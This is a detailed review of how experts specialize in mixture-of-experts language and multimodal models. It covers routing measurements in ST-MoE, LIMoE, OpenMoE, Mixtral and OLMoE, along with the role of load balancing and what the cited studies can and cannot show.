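The software divides each batch into groups and routes each group separately. An expert accepts a limited number of tokens per group, and any overflow skips the layer, so tokens compete for places only with others in their group. The balancing penalty also applies within each group. An encoder group has 2,048 tokens, so an even split would give each expert 64. A decoder group has 456, which would give each expert about 14.

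### The encoder experts

In every encoder layer, at least one expert specialized in mask tokens. Zoph and colleagues found others that mostly received one class of word:

| Speciality | Layer | Some of the tokens received |
|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1, 4, 6 | the numbered markers |
| Punctuation | 2, 6 | commas, colons, question marks |
| Conjunctions and articles | 3, 6 | the, The, a, and, or |
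| Verbs | 1 | died, falling, identified, fell, closed, left |
| Visual descriptions | 0 | dark, upper, outer, blue, inner, yellow |
| Proper names | 1 | Mart, Kent, Lorraine, Colin, Ken, Sam |
| Counting and numbers | 1 | 37, 19, Seven, 25, 2012, few |

(The layer numbers run from 0 to 6, which is one too many for six layers, so the exact positions are uncertain.)

Punctuation and function words still have their own experts in layer 6, at the end of the encoder, even though the hidden state at a comma has passed through many attention layers by then.

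The colour and position words differ slightly from the others because they have related meanings as well as the same part of speech. A router could still recognize "blue" and "upper" from the words alone, so grouping them doesn't require any understanding of the surrounding text.

The lists also include tokens that don't fit their labels. The visual expert received "her", "know" and "mama", and the number expert received "who" and "dead". The names expert received many fragments, such as "Gr", "Ga" and "Q". Zoph and colleagues explain that the model splits words missing from its vocabulary, so "Kenneth" may become "Ken", "ne" and "th". An expert for capitalized beginnings of words would have produced much the same list as an expert for names.

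More importantly, the paper warns that its examples were extracted "from many examples without a clear semantic or syntactic specialization". The table covers about a dozen of the encoder's 192 experts (6 × 32). The paper doesn't say how many of the others had a recognizable speciality, so we can't tell whether shallow experts are typical of this model or just the easiest to recognize.

### One measurement: where the mask tokens go

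Zoph and colleagues did measure one thing, namely how widely each layer spreads the mask tokens over its experts. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of mask tokens that goes to expert *i*, the entropy of the routing is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{32}p_i\ln p_i$$

The entropy *H* is 0 if all mask tokens go to one expert and ln 32, about 3.5, if they are spread evenly over all 32. The value *e<sup>H</sup>* is the number of experts over which an even split would give the same entropy.

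In the encoder, the entropy is 2.2 in the first MoE layer (equivalent to about nine experts), between 1.6 and 1.8 in the next four, and 1.2 in the last (about three experts). In the decoder, it is 3.4 in all six layers, equivalent to about 30 of the 32 experts.

The fall from nine to three suggests that the router was responding to something the markers all have in common, most obviously that they are markers. The encoder has to infer what belongs in each gap, so the markers' hidden states ought to become more different from one another through the layers. If those differences had governed the routing, the markers would have scattered instead of becoming more concentrated.

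However, mask tokens are an artificial case, since they exist only for the gap-filling exercise, and next-word models such as GLaM have none. They are also far easier to tell apart from other tokens than verbs are from nouns. Zoph and colleagues published no such figures for verbs, names or punctuation, so the only evidence for those categories is the selected lists.

### Why the decoder experts did not specialize

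Zoph and colleagues found no meaningful specialization in the decoder, by grammar or by meaning. They suggest that the training task is responsible, because it makes the decoder's groups of tokens much smaller than the encoder's and fills more of each group with markers. The remaining words in a group therefore cover a narrower range of meanings, which leaves the experts less to divide.

In ST-MoE-L, markers made up an estimated one in four tokens of the decoder text, but only 5.5% of the encoder text. The encoder texts were 512 tokens long and the decoder texts 114. If a gap hides three tokens on average, a common setting for this exercise, each gap adds four tokens to the decoder text (the marker and the three missing tokens). A decoder text then has about 28 markers, and the same 28 appear in the encoder text.

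With an even load, each of the 32 experts takes about 3% of the tokens. The encoder's markers would then fill fewer than two experts, and the decoder's would fill about eight. Load balancing alone would thus push the decoder's entropy up to about ln 8, or 2.1. The measured value is 3.4, so the decoder's markers evidently go to far more than eight experts, and balancing leaves most of that spread unexplained.

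ST-MoE presents its explanation as a hypothesis and does not test it, which could be done by giving the decoder larger groups. The BASE model also predicted text from left to right, and many of its experts had clear word lists. This counts against the alternative explanation that a network writing text from left to right can't develop specialized experts. The cause is more likely something particular to ST-MoE's decoder, such as its training exercise or its small groups.

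If the decoder's experts don't specialize, they may not be worth having. Zoph and colleagues propose testing a decoder without them in future work. Removing them would also speed up text generation.

### Many languages, but no language experts

Zoph and colleagues also traced token routing in a version of ST-MoE-L trained on text in more than 100 languages. They found no evidence that experts in the encoder specialized by language, even though languages such as French and Japanese share few words and little grammar. The experts again specialized in mask tokens, numbers, names and function words, across languages. One expert received the English "for" and the French "pour", along with Chinese and Japanese words of similar function. Another received "of", "this", "le", "la" and "von", together with the Chinese and Japanese particles that mark possession.

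This makes "surface" a slightly awkward word for what the experts have in common. "For" and "pour" play similar grammatical roles but are different tokens, so a router that relied only on spelling would have no basis for grouping them. The router must have used something more abstract in the hidden state, though this is still a grammatical role and has little to do with the subject of the text.

According to ST-MoE, load balancing discourages experts from specializing by language. A group usually contains two to four passages, each in a single language. If all of them are in French, a French expert would attract 2,048 tokens when its even share is 64, and a Japanese expert would get none. The penalty for uneven load pushes the router away from such a division, so every expert has to process whatever languages appear. Lewis and colleagues had tried to avoid the same problem by shuffling tokens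 across the batch.

Zoph and colleagues tried balancing over the whole batch, but this usually made both the balance and the model worse, and they left the problem unsolved. It remains unclear whether the router would have separated languages under a penalty that allowed it.

The same argument applies to subjects, though ST-MoE makes it only for languages. Four web pages cover at most a handful of topics, so an expert for medicine would receive too many tokens in some groups and none in most others. Every group, however, has commas, articles and verbs. ST-MoE's lack of subject experts may therefore be due as much to Google's load balancing as to the router's own tendencies.

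*Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) found little sorting by language even in a model whose design seems to favour it. The model's router chooses experts once for a whole text, so it can't send commas and verbs to different experts. Texts in four languages had similar routing patterns, as did exam questions from six subject areas, whether the model had trained on English alone or on several languages. A second model, which routed each token separately, behaved very differently, so the result doesn't transfer directly to ST-MoE. But it does show that preventing a router from sorting by word class isn't enough to produce experts for languages or subjects.

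### Does the specialization help?

After presenting their lists, Zoph and colleagues ask why models without learned routing perform so well. They cite hash layers and THOR, a 2021 translation model by Zuo and colleagues that selects experts at random during both training and inference. While an expert in a hash layer always receives the same words, an expert in THOR receives a random sample of all tokens, so it cannot specialize in one kind.

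THOR still scored 2 points higher than Switch Transformers on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. This translation result may not carry over to general language models, but it adds to the doubt, first raised by hash layers, about whether coherent groups of tokens help a model. Zoph and colleagues recommended a large study of learned and random routing at different scales.

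### How the 2022 review presented the evidence

The review by Fedus and colleagues, published later in 2022, summarized these findings in a page and a half. All three of its authors had also worked on *ST-MoE*. They begin with the translation experts, then reprint eight rows of the BASE table and most of the ST-MoE table. They see a resemblance between the two sets of experts and call the specialization of some ST-MoE experts, such as the one for articles, "shallow".

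The two tables are partly similar, since both have experts for numbers and for verbs. This overlap is unlikely to be a quirk of one design, because the models were quite different. One predicted the next word and had a single MoE layer with strict quotas, while the other filled in missing text and had six MoE layers in its encoder with a balancing penalty.

But the table captions wrongly suggest that two independent studies found the same six kinds of expert. Both captions have the same list, though some of its categories, such as punctuation, appear in the rows of the ST-MoE table but not in those of the BASE table. The list probably ended up under the BASE table by mistake.

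The review also leaves out Zoph and colleagues' warning that they had selected their examples and that many other experts had no clear speciality. Because it also omits the remark about BASE experts that depend on longer context, readers don't see the main reasons to doubt that the tables are representative. The two neat tables and the word "shallow" could easily have been taken as a general description of what experts do.

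Fedus and colleagues applied "shallow" only to particular experts. They wrote that specialization varies in complexity, from the article "a" to past-tense verbs, though even the more complex example is a grammatical category. Herbst and colleagues describe a field divided between researchers who see experts specializing in surface-level syntax and those who see them specializing in broad areas such as coding or biology.

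The review is more cautious in its list of unfinished work than in its tables. It suggests that the apparent lack of specialization in ST-MoE's decoder might mean either that there were no useful patterns or that the patterns were hard to see, and it calls for more research on where in a model expert layers are worthwhile. It also calls for more careful methods that take account of context, which lists of tokens leave out. Two research groups had released trained MoE models by then, so people outside the large laboratories could study these questions.

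The sparse autoencoder, one method that goes beyond token lists, is a trained model that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features, many of which people can interpret. *SAE Interprets MoE* applied it four years after the review. Some of its labels, such as "numeric strings and identifiers", would fit into the ST-MoE table. Others, such as "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics", combine subjects in a way nobody would expect from a list of word classes.

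## Experts in models of images and text, from 2022

Image models are a useful test of how general the finding is, because patches of a photograph lack the spelling and part of speech that make it easy to read a surface pattern into a list of words. In June 2022, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues at Google presented LIMoE (Language-Image Mixture of Experts), in which photographs and captions share experts. In *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE*, they call it the first large mixture-of-experts model to handle more than one type of data, or modality.

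### One network for patches and captions

LIMoE learns to match images with their captions. It cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers the same length as a text token's. Patches and text tokens pass through the same attention steps, routers and experts, and the routers receive no label marking which are which. The image and the caption go through separately, so patches never exchange information with caption tokens. Finally, the model averages the tokens of each to get one vector *u* for the image and one vector *v* for the caption.

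For a batch of *n* pairs, the training loss for pair *j* is

$$L_j=-\tfrac12\ln\frac{e^{u_j\cdot v_j/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{u_j\cdot v_k/T}}-\tfrac12\ln\frac{e^{u_j\cdot v_j/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{u_k\cdot v_j/T}}$$

The left-hand term is small when the image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and the right-hand term is small when the caption matches its own image better than the other images. The number *T*, which the model also learns, sets how much small differences count.

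Lewis and colleagues suggested that words share a BASE expert because similar words tend to follow them. LIMoE doesn't predict the next word, so that explanation can't apply to it.

### How a balanced router can lose the text

As in ST-MoE, each expert in LIMoE can process only a limited number of tokens, and any tokens over the limit skip the layer. In these experiments, images supplied between 3 and 17 times as many tokens as captions. The standard test model had 32 experts per layer and received 196 image patches and 16 text tokens for each image-caption pair, so text made up about 7.5% of the tokens.

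Mustafa and colleagues found that routers tend to separate images and text on their own, and that with so little text they may send all of it to a single expert. The standard model has 212 tokens per image-text pair and 32 experts, so an even share is about 6.6 tokens per expert. If one expert received all the text but had room for only an even share, it would drop at least nine of every 16 text tokens.

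The usual balancing losses barely change when this happens, because they add up the load over all tokens and most of those are patches. In the standard model, the router could spread the patches perfectly evenly, drop every text token, and still bring one of these losses to within 0.5% of its minimum. Training with only the usual losses was unstable, and the resulting model picked the right category name for only 17.5% of photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. A comparable model trained with the losses that Mustafa and colleagues designed reached 57.2%.

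The imbalance isn't the whole explanation. When they enlarged the patches so that images and captions both had 16 tokens, the usual losses gave 26.8% and the new ones 40.7%.

### Two entropy losses

The new losses treat each modality separately, and both use the entropy *H*, the measure of spread that Zoph and colleagues applied to mask tokens. Let *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) be the router's weights for token *i*, out of *n* tokens of one modality, and let *p̄* be the average of those weights over the *n* tokens. Then

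$$\Omega_{\text{local}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H\bigl(p(x_i)\bigr),\qquad \Omega_{\text{global}}=-H(\bar p)$$

The local loss is low when the router makes a clear choice for each token. The global loss is low when the tokens, taken together, use many experts. With two experts, A and B, three ways of routing text compare as follows:

| How the router treats text tokens | Local | Global | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
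| Half the weight on A and half on B, for every token | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| All the weight on A, for every token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All the weight on A for half the tokens, on B for the rest | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

When Mustafa and colleagues added only the local loss, the router confidently chose the same expert every time, as in the middle row. Adding the global loss moved it toward the bottom row.

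The two losses sum to the negative of the mutual information between tokens and experts, where mutual information is the amount by which knowing the token reduces uncertainty about the expert. Training with both losses therefore encourages the router to sort text tokens, but doesn't favor any particular way of sorting them. Sorting by part of speech, by subject or by an arbitrary table like that of a hash layer would give the same total loss if the experts' loads came out equal.

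Mustafa and colleagues didn't want to force a small amount of text through all 32 experts, so they gave the global loss a threshold τ:

$$\Omega^{\tau}_{\text{global}}=\max\{0,\ \tau-H(\bar p)\},\qquad \tau=\ln S$$

The loss is zero once text is spread at least as widely as an even split over *S* experts. The largest model uses an *S* of 4 for text, which makes the threshold τ about 1.39. An even split over only two experts has an entropy of 0.69, which leaves a loss of 0.69. An uneven split over more than four experts can also meet the threshold, so *S* is a soft minimum on the number of experts that handle text.

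In trials with smaller models, the number of experts that handled text followed *S* closely. As long as text had enough experts, their exact number made little difference to accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from 22% to 56% in seven runs with *S* = 4, but was between 55% and 58% in every run with *S* at 6.5 or above.

### What the image experts received

The largest model, LIMoE-H/14, has 5.6 billion parameters and uses 675 million for each token. Twelve of its 32 layers contain 32 experts each, and the router picks one per token. In the 18th layer, Mustafa and colleagues found image experts for hands, eyes, textures, animals, food and doors. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's announcement of the model, *LIMoE* by Mustafa and Riquelme (2022), also shows experts for wheels, striped and solid textures, door handles, plants, and sea and sky. The announcement adds that most LIMoE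 models have an expert for patches containing writing.

Mustafa and colleagues explain how they chose their examples for only two smaller models, which have eight experts per layer. For these, they showed some of the ImageNet patches that the router assigned with the highest confidence, because each expert received thousands, too many to go through. This selects the clearest cases, as with the translation experts of 2017. They give no percentages for any visual category.

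The labels also look too narrow given the experts' likely loads. An average expert in the largest model receives about 3% of all tokens, and eyes surely fill much less than 3% of the area of ordinary photographs. Most of the tokens that an eye expert with an average load receives must therefore show something other than eyes.

### The text experts: a preliminary analysis

The largest model processed about 27 image tokens for every text token. If every expert carried the same load, the text would fill slightly more than one of the 32. In practice three or four experts handled the text, in line with the threshold of 4. If four experts each carried an average load and an equal share of the text, more than two thirds of their tokens would still be image patches.

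Mustafa and colleagues tagged the text tokens as nouns, verbs, adjectives, prepositions or determiners (words such as "the") and counted what each expert received. They call the analysis preliminary, partly because the model splits words into fragments that are hard to tag. Some experts processed a bit of everything, among them two in layer 6 and two in layer 31. Others received mostly padding, the blank tokens that bring a short caption up to 16. In layer 14, one expert received nouns, adjectives and some padding, but no verbs, prepositions or determiners. Another took mostly padding and very few nouns or adjectives. (The appendix gives both the same number, presumably by mistake.)

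This evidence is much weaker than later summaries suggest. *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* (2022) reports without qualification that LIMoE's text experts specialized in nouns and adjectives. An apparent noun expert could also result from the training data. A quarter of the images in each training batch had artificial captions, made by joining category names with commas. These captions presumably contain few verbs or prepositions, so an expert that received mainly those captions would look like it specialized in nouns.

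### Is "shallow" the right word for images?

Experts that receive colours, lines and stripes can fairly be called "shallow", since these features are a visual counterpart to spelling. Fedus and colleagues describe LIMoE's experts as specializing in features that range from basic textures to objects such as wheels and door handles. A wheel is a more complex category than the article "a" because it is a recognizable part of an object. But it isn't a domain, since wheels appear in pictures of traffic, farms and toys.

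Still, wheels look alike, so an expert could group them by appearance. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that experts grouped drawings by visual similarity in a model that learned to reconstruct them without category labels. Some drawings of cats that looked like faces went to the expert for faces. An expert's position in the network may matter too. *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* notes that in an earlier image-only model by Riquelme and colleagues, experts corresponded strongly to object categories only in the last few layers.

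Marsili, Kang and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026). They examined Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma-4, three open models that answer questions about images. For Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, they took the hidden states fed to the routers, found the nearest neighbours of each one, and counted how many shared its label. Each kind of label had 12 categories of equal size, so about 8% would match by chance.

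In the router's input, text tokens clustered by part of speech more than by the dataset they came from. In the same layers, image tokens clustered by dataset (medical scans, satellite photographs and so on) far more than by average colour or position in the picture, so their grouping was closer to one by subject. One likely reason is that a separate vision network does much of the interpretation before image tokens reach the language model's first layer.

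Average colour is a crude control, though, because tissue slides in one dataset also share their staining and magnification. Marsili and colleagues therefore also compared 200 object categories within a single dataset. The further apart two categories were in meaning, the less the experts they used overlapped, with a correlation of −0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. Related things often look alike, but Marsili and colleagues point out that jellyfish and sea slugs also shared many experts despite looking different.

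They then tried to identify domain experts from the router alone. They multiplied each expert's router vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final hidden state into vocabulary scores, and took the ten highest-scoring items. An expert counted as medical if a model classified at least nine of the ten as medical. In layer 18 of Qwen3-VL, this method identified 23 medical experts, 44 for mathematics and 34 for satellite and aerial images. The router did send data from each field more often to the matching group, though this was less clear for mathematical text. But unless some experts were counted twice, the three groups include 101 of the layer's 128 experts. That seems far too many for a general-purpose model, so the items were probably classified too generously.

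An experiment on the same three models in *Lit Up but Not Needed* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026), however, suggests that the experts respond to surface patterns. Ge and colleagues presented pictures drawn with keyboard characters as ordinary text. These characters reached the experts that normally receive only image tokens about as often as they would under random routing, and far more often than normal text did. The routing stayed the same when the characters were shuffled so that nobody could recognize the picture. The experts had responded to strings of characters that don't form language, regardless of what the pictures showed.

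### Where the modalities separate, and what encourages it

Mustafa and colleagues write that they didn't force experts to specialize, beyond encouraging diversity. They didn't apply the local loss to image patches, because it made results worse, and the global loss was rarely active for them, because patches already spread over many experts. The visual categories therefore emerged under little more than ordinary load balancing. For text, the losses encouraged the router to sort tokens and largely determined how many experts it used, but didn't determine the basis for sorting.

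The separation of images from text also emerged with the usual losses alone, although the router kept changing which experts it used most. The separation was partial, since most experts in the two eight-expert models handled both. Imposing the separation worked about as well as letting it emerge. When Mustafa and colleagues reserved five experts for text and 27 for images, accuracy was 56.8%, compared with 56.9% when the router could send images and text to any expert.

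Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, measured the separation layer by layer in a model that writes text and learned from images and text together from the start. It has eight experts per layer and uses one per token. Its balancing penalty doesn't distinguish between modalities. If *q* is the share of image tokens among an expert's tokens, the expert's specialization score is

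$$1-H(q),\qquad H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

An expert scores 1 if it receives only one modality and 0 if it receives equal amounts of both. The average score was high in the early layers, fell toward the middle and rose again in the last layers. Shukor and colleagues suggest that the middle layers hold more abstract features that apply to both modalities.

The size of the score is hard to interpret because it depends on the mix of image and text tokens in the data. If 90% of tokens come from images, even random routing gives each expert a score of about 0.53. Shukor and colleagues did find higher scores on the more unbalanced of their two datasets. The way the score changes across layers is more reliable, because the mix of tokens is the same in every layer and the pattern was similar on both datasets.

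Some models don't follow that curve. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model with 256 experts per layer that reads and generates images. Text experts dominated its early layers, while later layers had more image experts and more that took both. Largely the same image experts ran when the model described a picture and when it produced one. Overall, the model devoted more experts to text than to images. Qwen3-VL has the opposite imbalance. Ge and colleagues counted 983 experts that leaned almost entirely toward images and only 89 that leaned as strongly toward text.

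Shukor and colleagues also report that learned routing predicted text better than a fixed rule that sent images to one network and text to another. However, the learned version had eight experts, so it also had more parameters. LIMoE's comparison is fairer because both sides had 32 experts, and it showed no difference.

Other designers encourage the separation. *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026), a survey, describes a range from models with fixed networks for each modality to models such as Aria, whose experts came to specialize by modality although the router did not take it into account. In *SMoES*, Bo, Li and colleagues (2026) added a loss that favors dividing modalities among groups of experts, and report average gains of 0.9% on tasks with images and 4.2% on language-only tasks. Mustafa and colleagues had tried a loss with a similar aim in LIMoE,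 but ImageNet accuracy was 1.5% worse.

### Busy experts that the models can do without

Ge and colleagues tested whether the models need their image experts. They called an expert vision-exclusive if its share of image tokens was more than ten times its share of text tokens and above the average for its layer. In Qwen3-VL, 727 of the 6,144 experts met this definition, and they received a quarter of all image routing. Their outputs were about as large as those of other experts.

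Removing all 727 vision-exclusive experts, so that the router used the next-ranked experts instead, lowered average accuracy on five image tests by 0.8 points. Removing random sets of the same size lowered it by 2.4 points. In Kimi-VL and Gemma-4, too, removing the vision-exclusive experts hurt performance no more than removing random ones.

Ge and colleagues then switched off every expert, but only for image tokens or only for text tokens:

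| Model | Loss with no experts for image tokens | Loss with no experts for text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 3 points | 45 points |
| Kimi-VL | 2 points | 37 points |
| Gemma-4 | 26 points | 37 points |

Gemma-4 clearly needs experts for its image tokens, though it can do without the vision-exclusive ones. Ge and colleagues can't explain why it differs from the other two models. Reading text in images was the only ability that got worse in all three.

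Ge and colleagues also traced many of Kimi-VL's vision-exclusive experts to load balancing. The model balances load by adding a learned number to each expert's score. When they set these numbers to zero in the finished model, the count of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53, and no test result changed by more than five points, which is within the noise. Their explanation is that images supply most of the tokens, so the easiest way to even out the load is to spread image tokens over experts that text doesn't need. The remaining 53 experts were also trained with balancing, so they don't show whether some separation would arise without it. Settling that would require a model trained without balancing.

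## Routing measured in open models, from 2024: OpenMoE, Mixtral and OLMoE

The tables for BASE and ST-MoE listed selected experts with a few tokens for each. They didn't show how often a word went to its listed expert, or how many experts had no recognizable speciality. In 2024, three research groups described MoE models whose parameters anyone could download, and measured their routing over large collections of text. The OpenMoE and OLMoE groups also released checkpoints, copies of a model from different points in training, which let researchers see when a routing pattern appears and whether it lasts.

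The three models divide the work differently, so the same percentage can mean different things in each:

| Model | Experts per MoE layer | Experts per token | Share of tokens per expert under even routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMoE-8B | 32 | 2 | 6.25% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |

### OpenMoE: topics, languages and tasks

*OpenMoE* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studies a model with 8 billion parameters, about 2 billion of which are used for each token. Only one layer in six has experts. Most of the paper's plots show the third of these MoE layers, where the hidden state has already passed through many attention layers.

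They first compared text from different sources, including web pages, books, scientific papers and code. Tokens from each source spread over the 32 experts in nearly the same way, although expert 21 received slightly more code and expert 10 slightly more text from books. Four programming languages (Assembly, BlitzMax, Java and Python) also had similar distributions.

Routing differed more between human languages. In a set of talks translated into 12 languages, experts 5 and 16 received a large share of the Chinese text, in both simplified and traditional characters, and expert 14 received a large share of the Japanese and Korean. Routing also differed between conversations about different tasks, most clearly for those about mathematics.

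Vocabulary could explain these differences. OpenMoE's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and texts in different languages mostly use different ones. Xue and colleagues attribute the mathematics result to special symbols, and their list of each expert's top tokens supports this. Expert 21, which received much of the code and mathematics, mostly took "=", "and" and line breaks, so it may specialize in those tokens rather than in mathematics.

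### Does the token alone decide?

Xue and colleagues plotted which experts individual tokens went to across many contexts. The token "ed" ends words as different as "preferred" and "led", and "an" occurs both in "an apple" and in "another", yet each token went to only a few experts. They concluded that routing depends mainly on the token's identity and hardly at all on context, and called this context-independent specialization.

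The experts also grouped similar tokens. Expert 31's top ten tokens included "can", "will" and "would", and expert 30's included "have", "has" and "had". These resemble the groups of possessives and numbers in BASE. Roller and colleagues found that imposing a similar arrangement in a hash layer raised prediction error.

At one point Xue and colleagues write that a token always goes to the same expert, but their list of each expert's top tokens suggests otherwise. Line breaks are among the top tokens of experts 0, 21 and 30. The router sends each token to only two experts, so something other than the token's identity must have affected which of the three a given line break reached.

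OpenMoE was also a weak model. It got about 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, which is close to guessing. A better model might make more use of context, but Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern in DeepSeek-MoE, which does much better on MMLU. They did not see it in Mixtral.

### Routing that settles early

Xue and colleagues compared OpenMoE checkpoints 200 billion training tokens apart and found that the tokens "ed" and "an" each kept almost the same preferred experts throughout, even though the training changed during that time. After 780 billion tokens, they cut the share of code in the training data from about 52% to 15% and switched from a mix of objectives that included gap-filling to ordinary next-word prediction.

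The OpenMoE researchers infer that routing stays fixed because each expert learns to process the tokens it receives. Suppose "ed" usually goes to expert 31. If the router sends an "ed" to expert 12, which has not learned to process it, the prediction gets much worse, and training pushes the router back toward expert 31. The gate in a BASE layer produces a similar feedback loop, since an expert that does well on a kind of token receives more tokens of that kind.

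This explanation is plausible but untested. Engmann and colleagues later found that switching off most of the active experts at a token position in OLMoE's early layers did little damage, which casts some doubt on the claim that changing one expert would be so harmful. But leaving an expert out may do less harm than substituting one that was never trained on the token.

Xue and colleagues also suggest that the router learned its assignments around the warm-up stage, at the start of training. Their first checkpoint comes too late to show this, because the model had already seen nearly a fifth of its training text by then.

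Fixed routing can cause problems when the text differs from the training data. Each OpenMoE expert accepts a limited number of tokens, and the model had learned to balance the load across experts on its training text. Instructions and conversations contain a different mix of tokens, so some experts filled up and tokens late in the text skipped those experts. Further training on conversations didn't solve the problem.

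Xue and colleagues suspect that the skipped tokens explain why OpenMoE's score on a ten-point scale fell from 4.69 in the first turn of a conversation to 3.26 in the second. However, the score of TinyLLaMA, a model without experts, fell slightly more, from 4.08 to 2.54, so the comparison doesn't show that routing caused OpenMoE's drop.

### Mixtral: similar routing for biology and philosophy

Jiang and colleagues tested whether Mixtral's experts specialize in subjects such as mathematics, biology and philosophy. They counted how often tokens were assigned to each expert in the first, middle and last layers, using text from the Pile, a collection sorted by source. The distributions for scientific papers from arXiv, biomedical abstracts and philosophy papers were very similar in all three layers. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics exercises differed slightly, probably because it covers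 a narrow range of language.

"Mixtral of Experts" did find regularities in grammar and formatting. In samples of text coloured by expert, "self" in Python code and "Question" in English each often went to a single expert. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers. These observations come from a few samples, so the evidence that Mixtral routes by syntax is weaker than the evidence that it lacks topic experts.

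Jiang and colleagues also measured how often two consecutive tokens had the same first-choice expert:

| Source | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 14.0% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Code from GitHub | 14.9% | 28.1% | 19.7% |
| English Wikipedia | 14.4% | 23.6% | 25.3% |
| Random routing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

They repeated the count with both experts that each token uses. Under random routing, the second token would avoid both of the first token's experts with probability 6/8 × 5/7, or about 54%, so consecutive tokens would share at least one expert 46% of the time. In the middle layer, consecutive tokens shared at least one expert 62% to 67% of the time, depending on the source.

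Uneven load can't account for much of this. If the other experts shared the remaining tokens equally, one expert would have to be the first choice for about 44% of all tokens to produce the 24% first-choice figure, and Mixtral's load is far more even than that. Repeated indentation can't explain the figure for Wikipedia either.

If the router only looked up each token in a table, neighbouring words would share an expert only when the table assigned them both to it. Neighbouring words shared an expert more often in the middle layer than in the first, which suggests that the router was responding to something their hidden states have in common. That could be the phrase the words belong to, and not necessarily the topic.

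### How OLMoE's developers measured routing

Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a measure of how early routing settles, called router saturation. Let *E<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) be the set of *k* experts that process token *i* at checkpoint *t*, and let *T* be the end of training. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{saturation}(t)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|E_i(t)\cap E_i(T)|}{k}$$

If five of the eight experts a token is routed to at a checkpoint are still among its eight at the end of training, that token contributes 5/8, or 62.5%. Random routing would give 12.5%.

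After 20 billion tokens, saturation had reached about 60% in some layers. (The paper calls this 1% of training, but it is closer to 0.4% of the 5.1 trillion tokens.) At 40% of training, saturation had reached about 80%. OLMoE's routing therefore formed early, as OpenMoE's did, but it wasn't fixed. Even in the most settled layers, about three of a token's eight early experts were replaced, on average, by the end of training.

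Routing settled sooner in later layers, and much more slowly in the first layer than in the rest. That is surprising if routing depends mainly on the token, because the first layer's hidden state is closest to the token itself. Muennighoff and colleagues couldn't explain it and left it for further study.

The OLMoE paper also compares the model before and after training it to follow instructions. The overall load on each expert hardly changed, even without the balancing penalty. This is weaker evidence of stable routing than saturation, because individual tokens could change experts without altering the totals.

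Muennighoff and colleagues also measured domain specialization, the share of a domain's tokens routed to a given expert. Many of OLMoE's experts received far more or far less than the 12.5% expected by chance, especially for arXiv papers and code. In the clearest case, one first-layer expert received nearly every arXiv token. Tokens from ordinary web pages were spread much more evenly. Mixtral's shares stayed close to the 25% expected by chance for every source and layer.

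### Words in OLMoE: grammar or topic?

Vocabulary specialization, the share of a word's occurrences that reaches a given expert, was higher in later layers. In those layers, it also depended more on the word the model was about to predict than on the word it had just read. This fits Lewis and colleagues' suggestion that tokens might share a BASE expert because similar words tend to follow them.

For layer 7, Muennighoff and colleagues listed words by how often a given expert was the first choice for them. Random routing would make that expert the first choice about 1.6% of the time.

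| Expert | Some of its words, with the share of their occurrences |
|---|---|
| 7 | Jesus (98%), God (90%), pray (81%), Quran (80%) |
| 43 | Iraq (95%), Iran (92%), Singapore (88%), Egypt (86%) |
| 37 | Sunday (100%), Christmas (100%), Olympic (100%), rugby (100%) |
| 4 | sq (89%), PCR (46%), median (41%) |
| 23 | Therefore (55%), So (46%), And (44%), But (38%) |

Several of these lists look much more like topics than the possessives and numbers in BASE do. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers ranked the words. Lewis and colleagues listed the tokens each expert received most often, which favours common words, and the OpenMoE lists seem to use the same ranking. Muennighoff and colleagues ranked each word by the share of its occurrences that went to the expert, which favours rarer words with a narrow use. The same expert could therefore appear to specialize in grammar under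 the first method and in religion under the second.

Some of the high percentages may rest on few examples, since a word needed only ten occurrences to qualify. Common connecting words were less tied to one expert. For more than 60% of the occurrences of "But", the router's first choice was an expert other than 23, so context probably affected where the word went. Expert 48, which also receives connecting words, was active together with expert 23 at a rate of about 60%.

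### Why OLMoE has domain specialization and Mixtral has little

Muennighoff and colleagues applied the same domain measure to both models, so the choice of measure alone can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that a model with 64 experts per layer can divide text more finely than one with eight.

But experts can specialize by domain even when there are only eight of them. *ReMoE* (2024) compares two small models with eight experts per layer. In the standard one, most experts received about the same share of every domain. In the other, which used a different routing function, a single expert in the middle of the network received more than half of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub and the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

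Another possible cause is upcycling, which means starting from an ordinary model and making each expert from a copy of its feed-forward network. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mixtral was upcycled from Mistral 7B. Experts that begin as near-copies may remain similar, which would give the router less basis for choosing between them. Xue and colleagues offer the same explanation for Mixtral's lack of context-independent routing.

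Both groups refer to the same online post by Tianle Cai, and the Mixtral paper doesn't mention upcycling. But the hypothesis fits Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that vocabulary specialization was also weaker in Mixtral. If words separate domains, a router that is less tied to words should also separate domains less.

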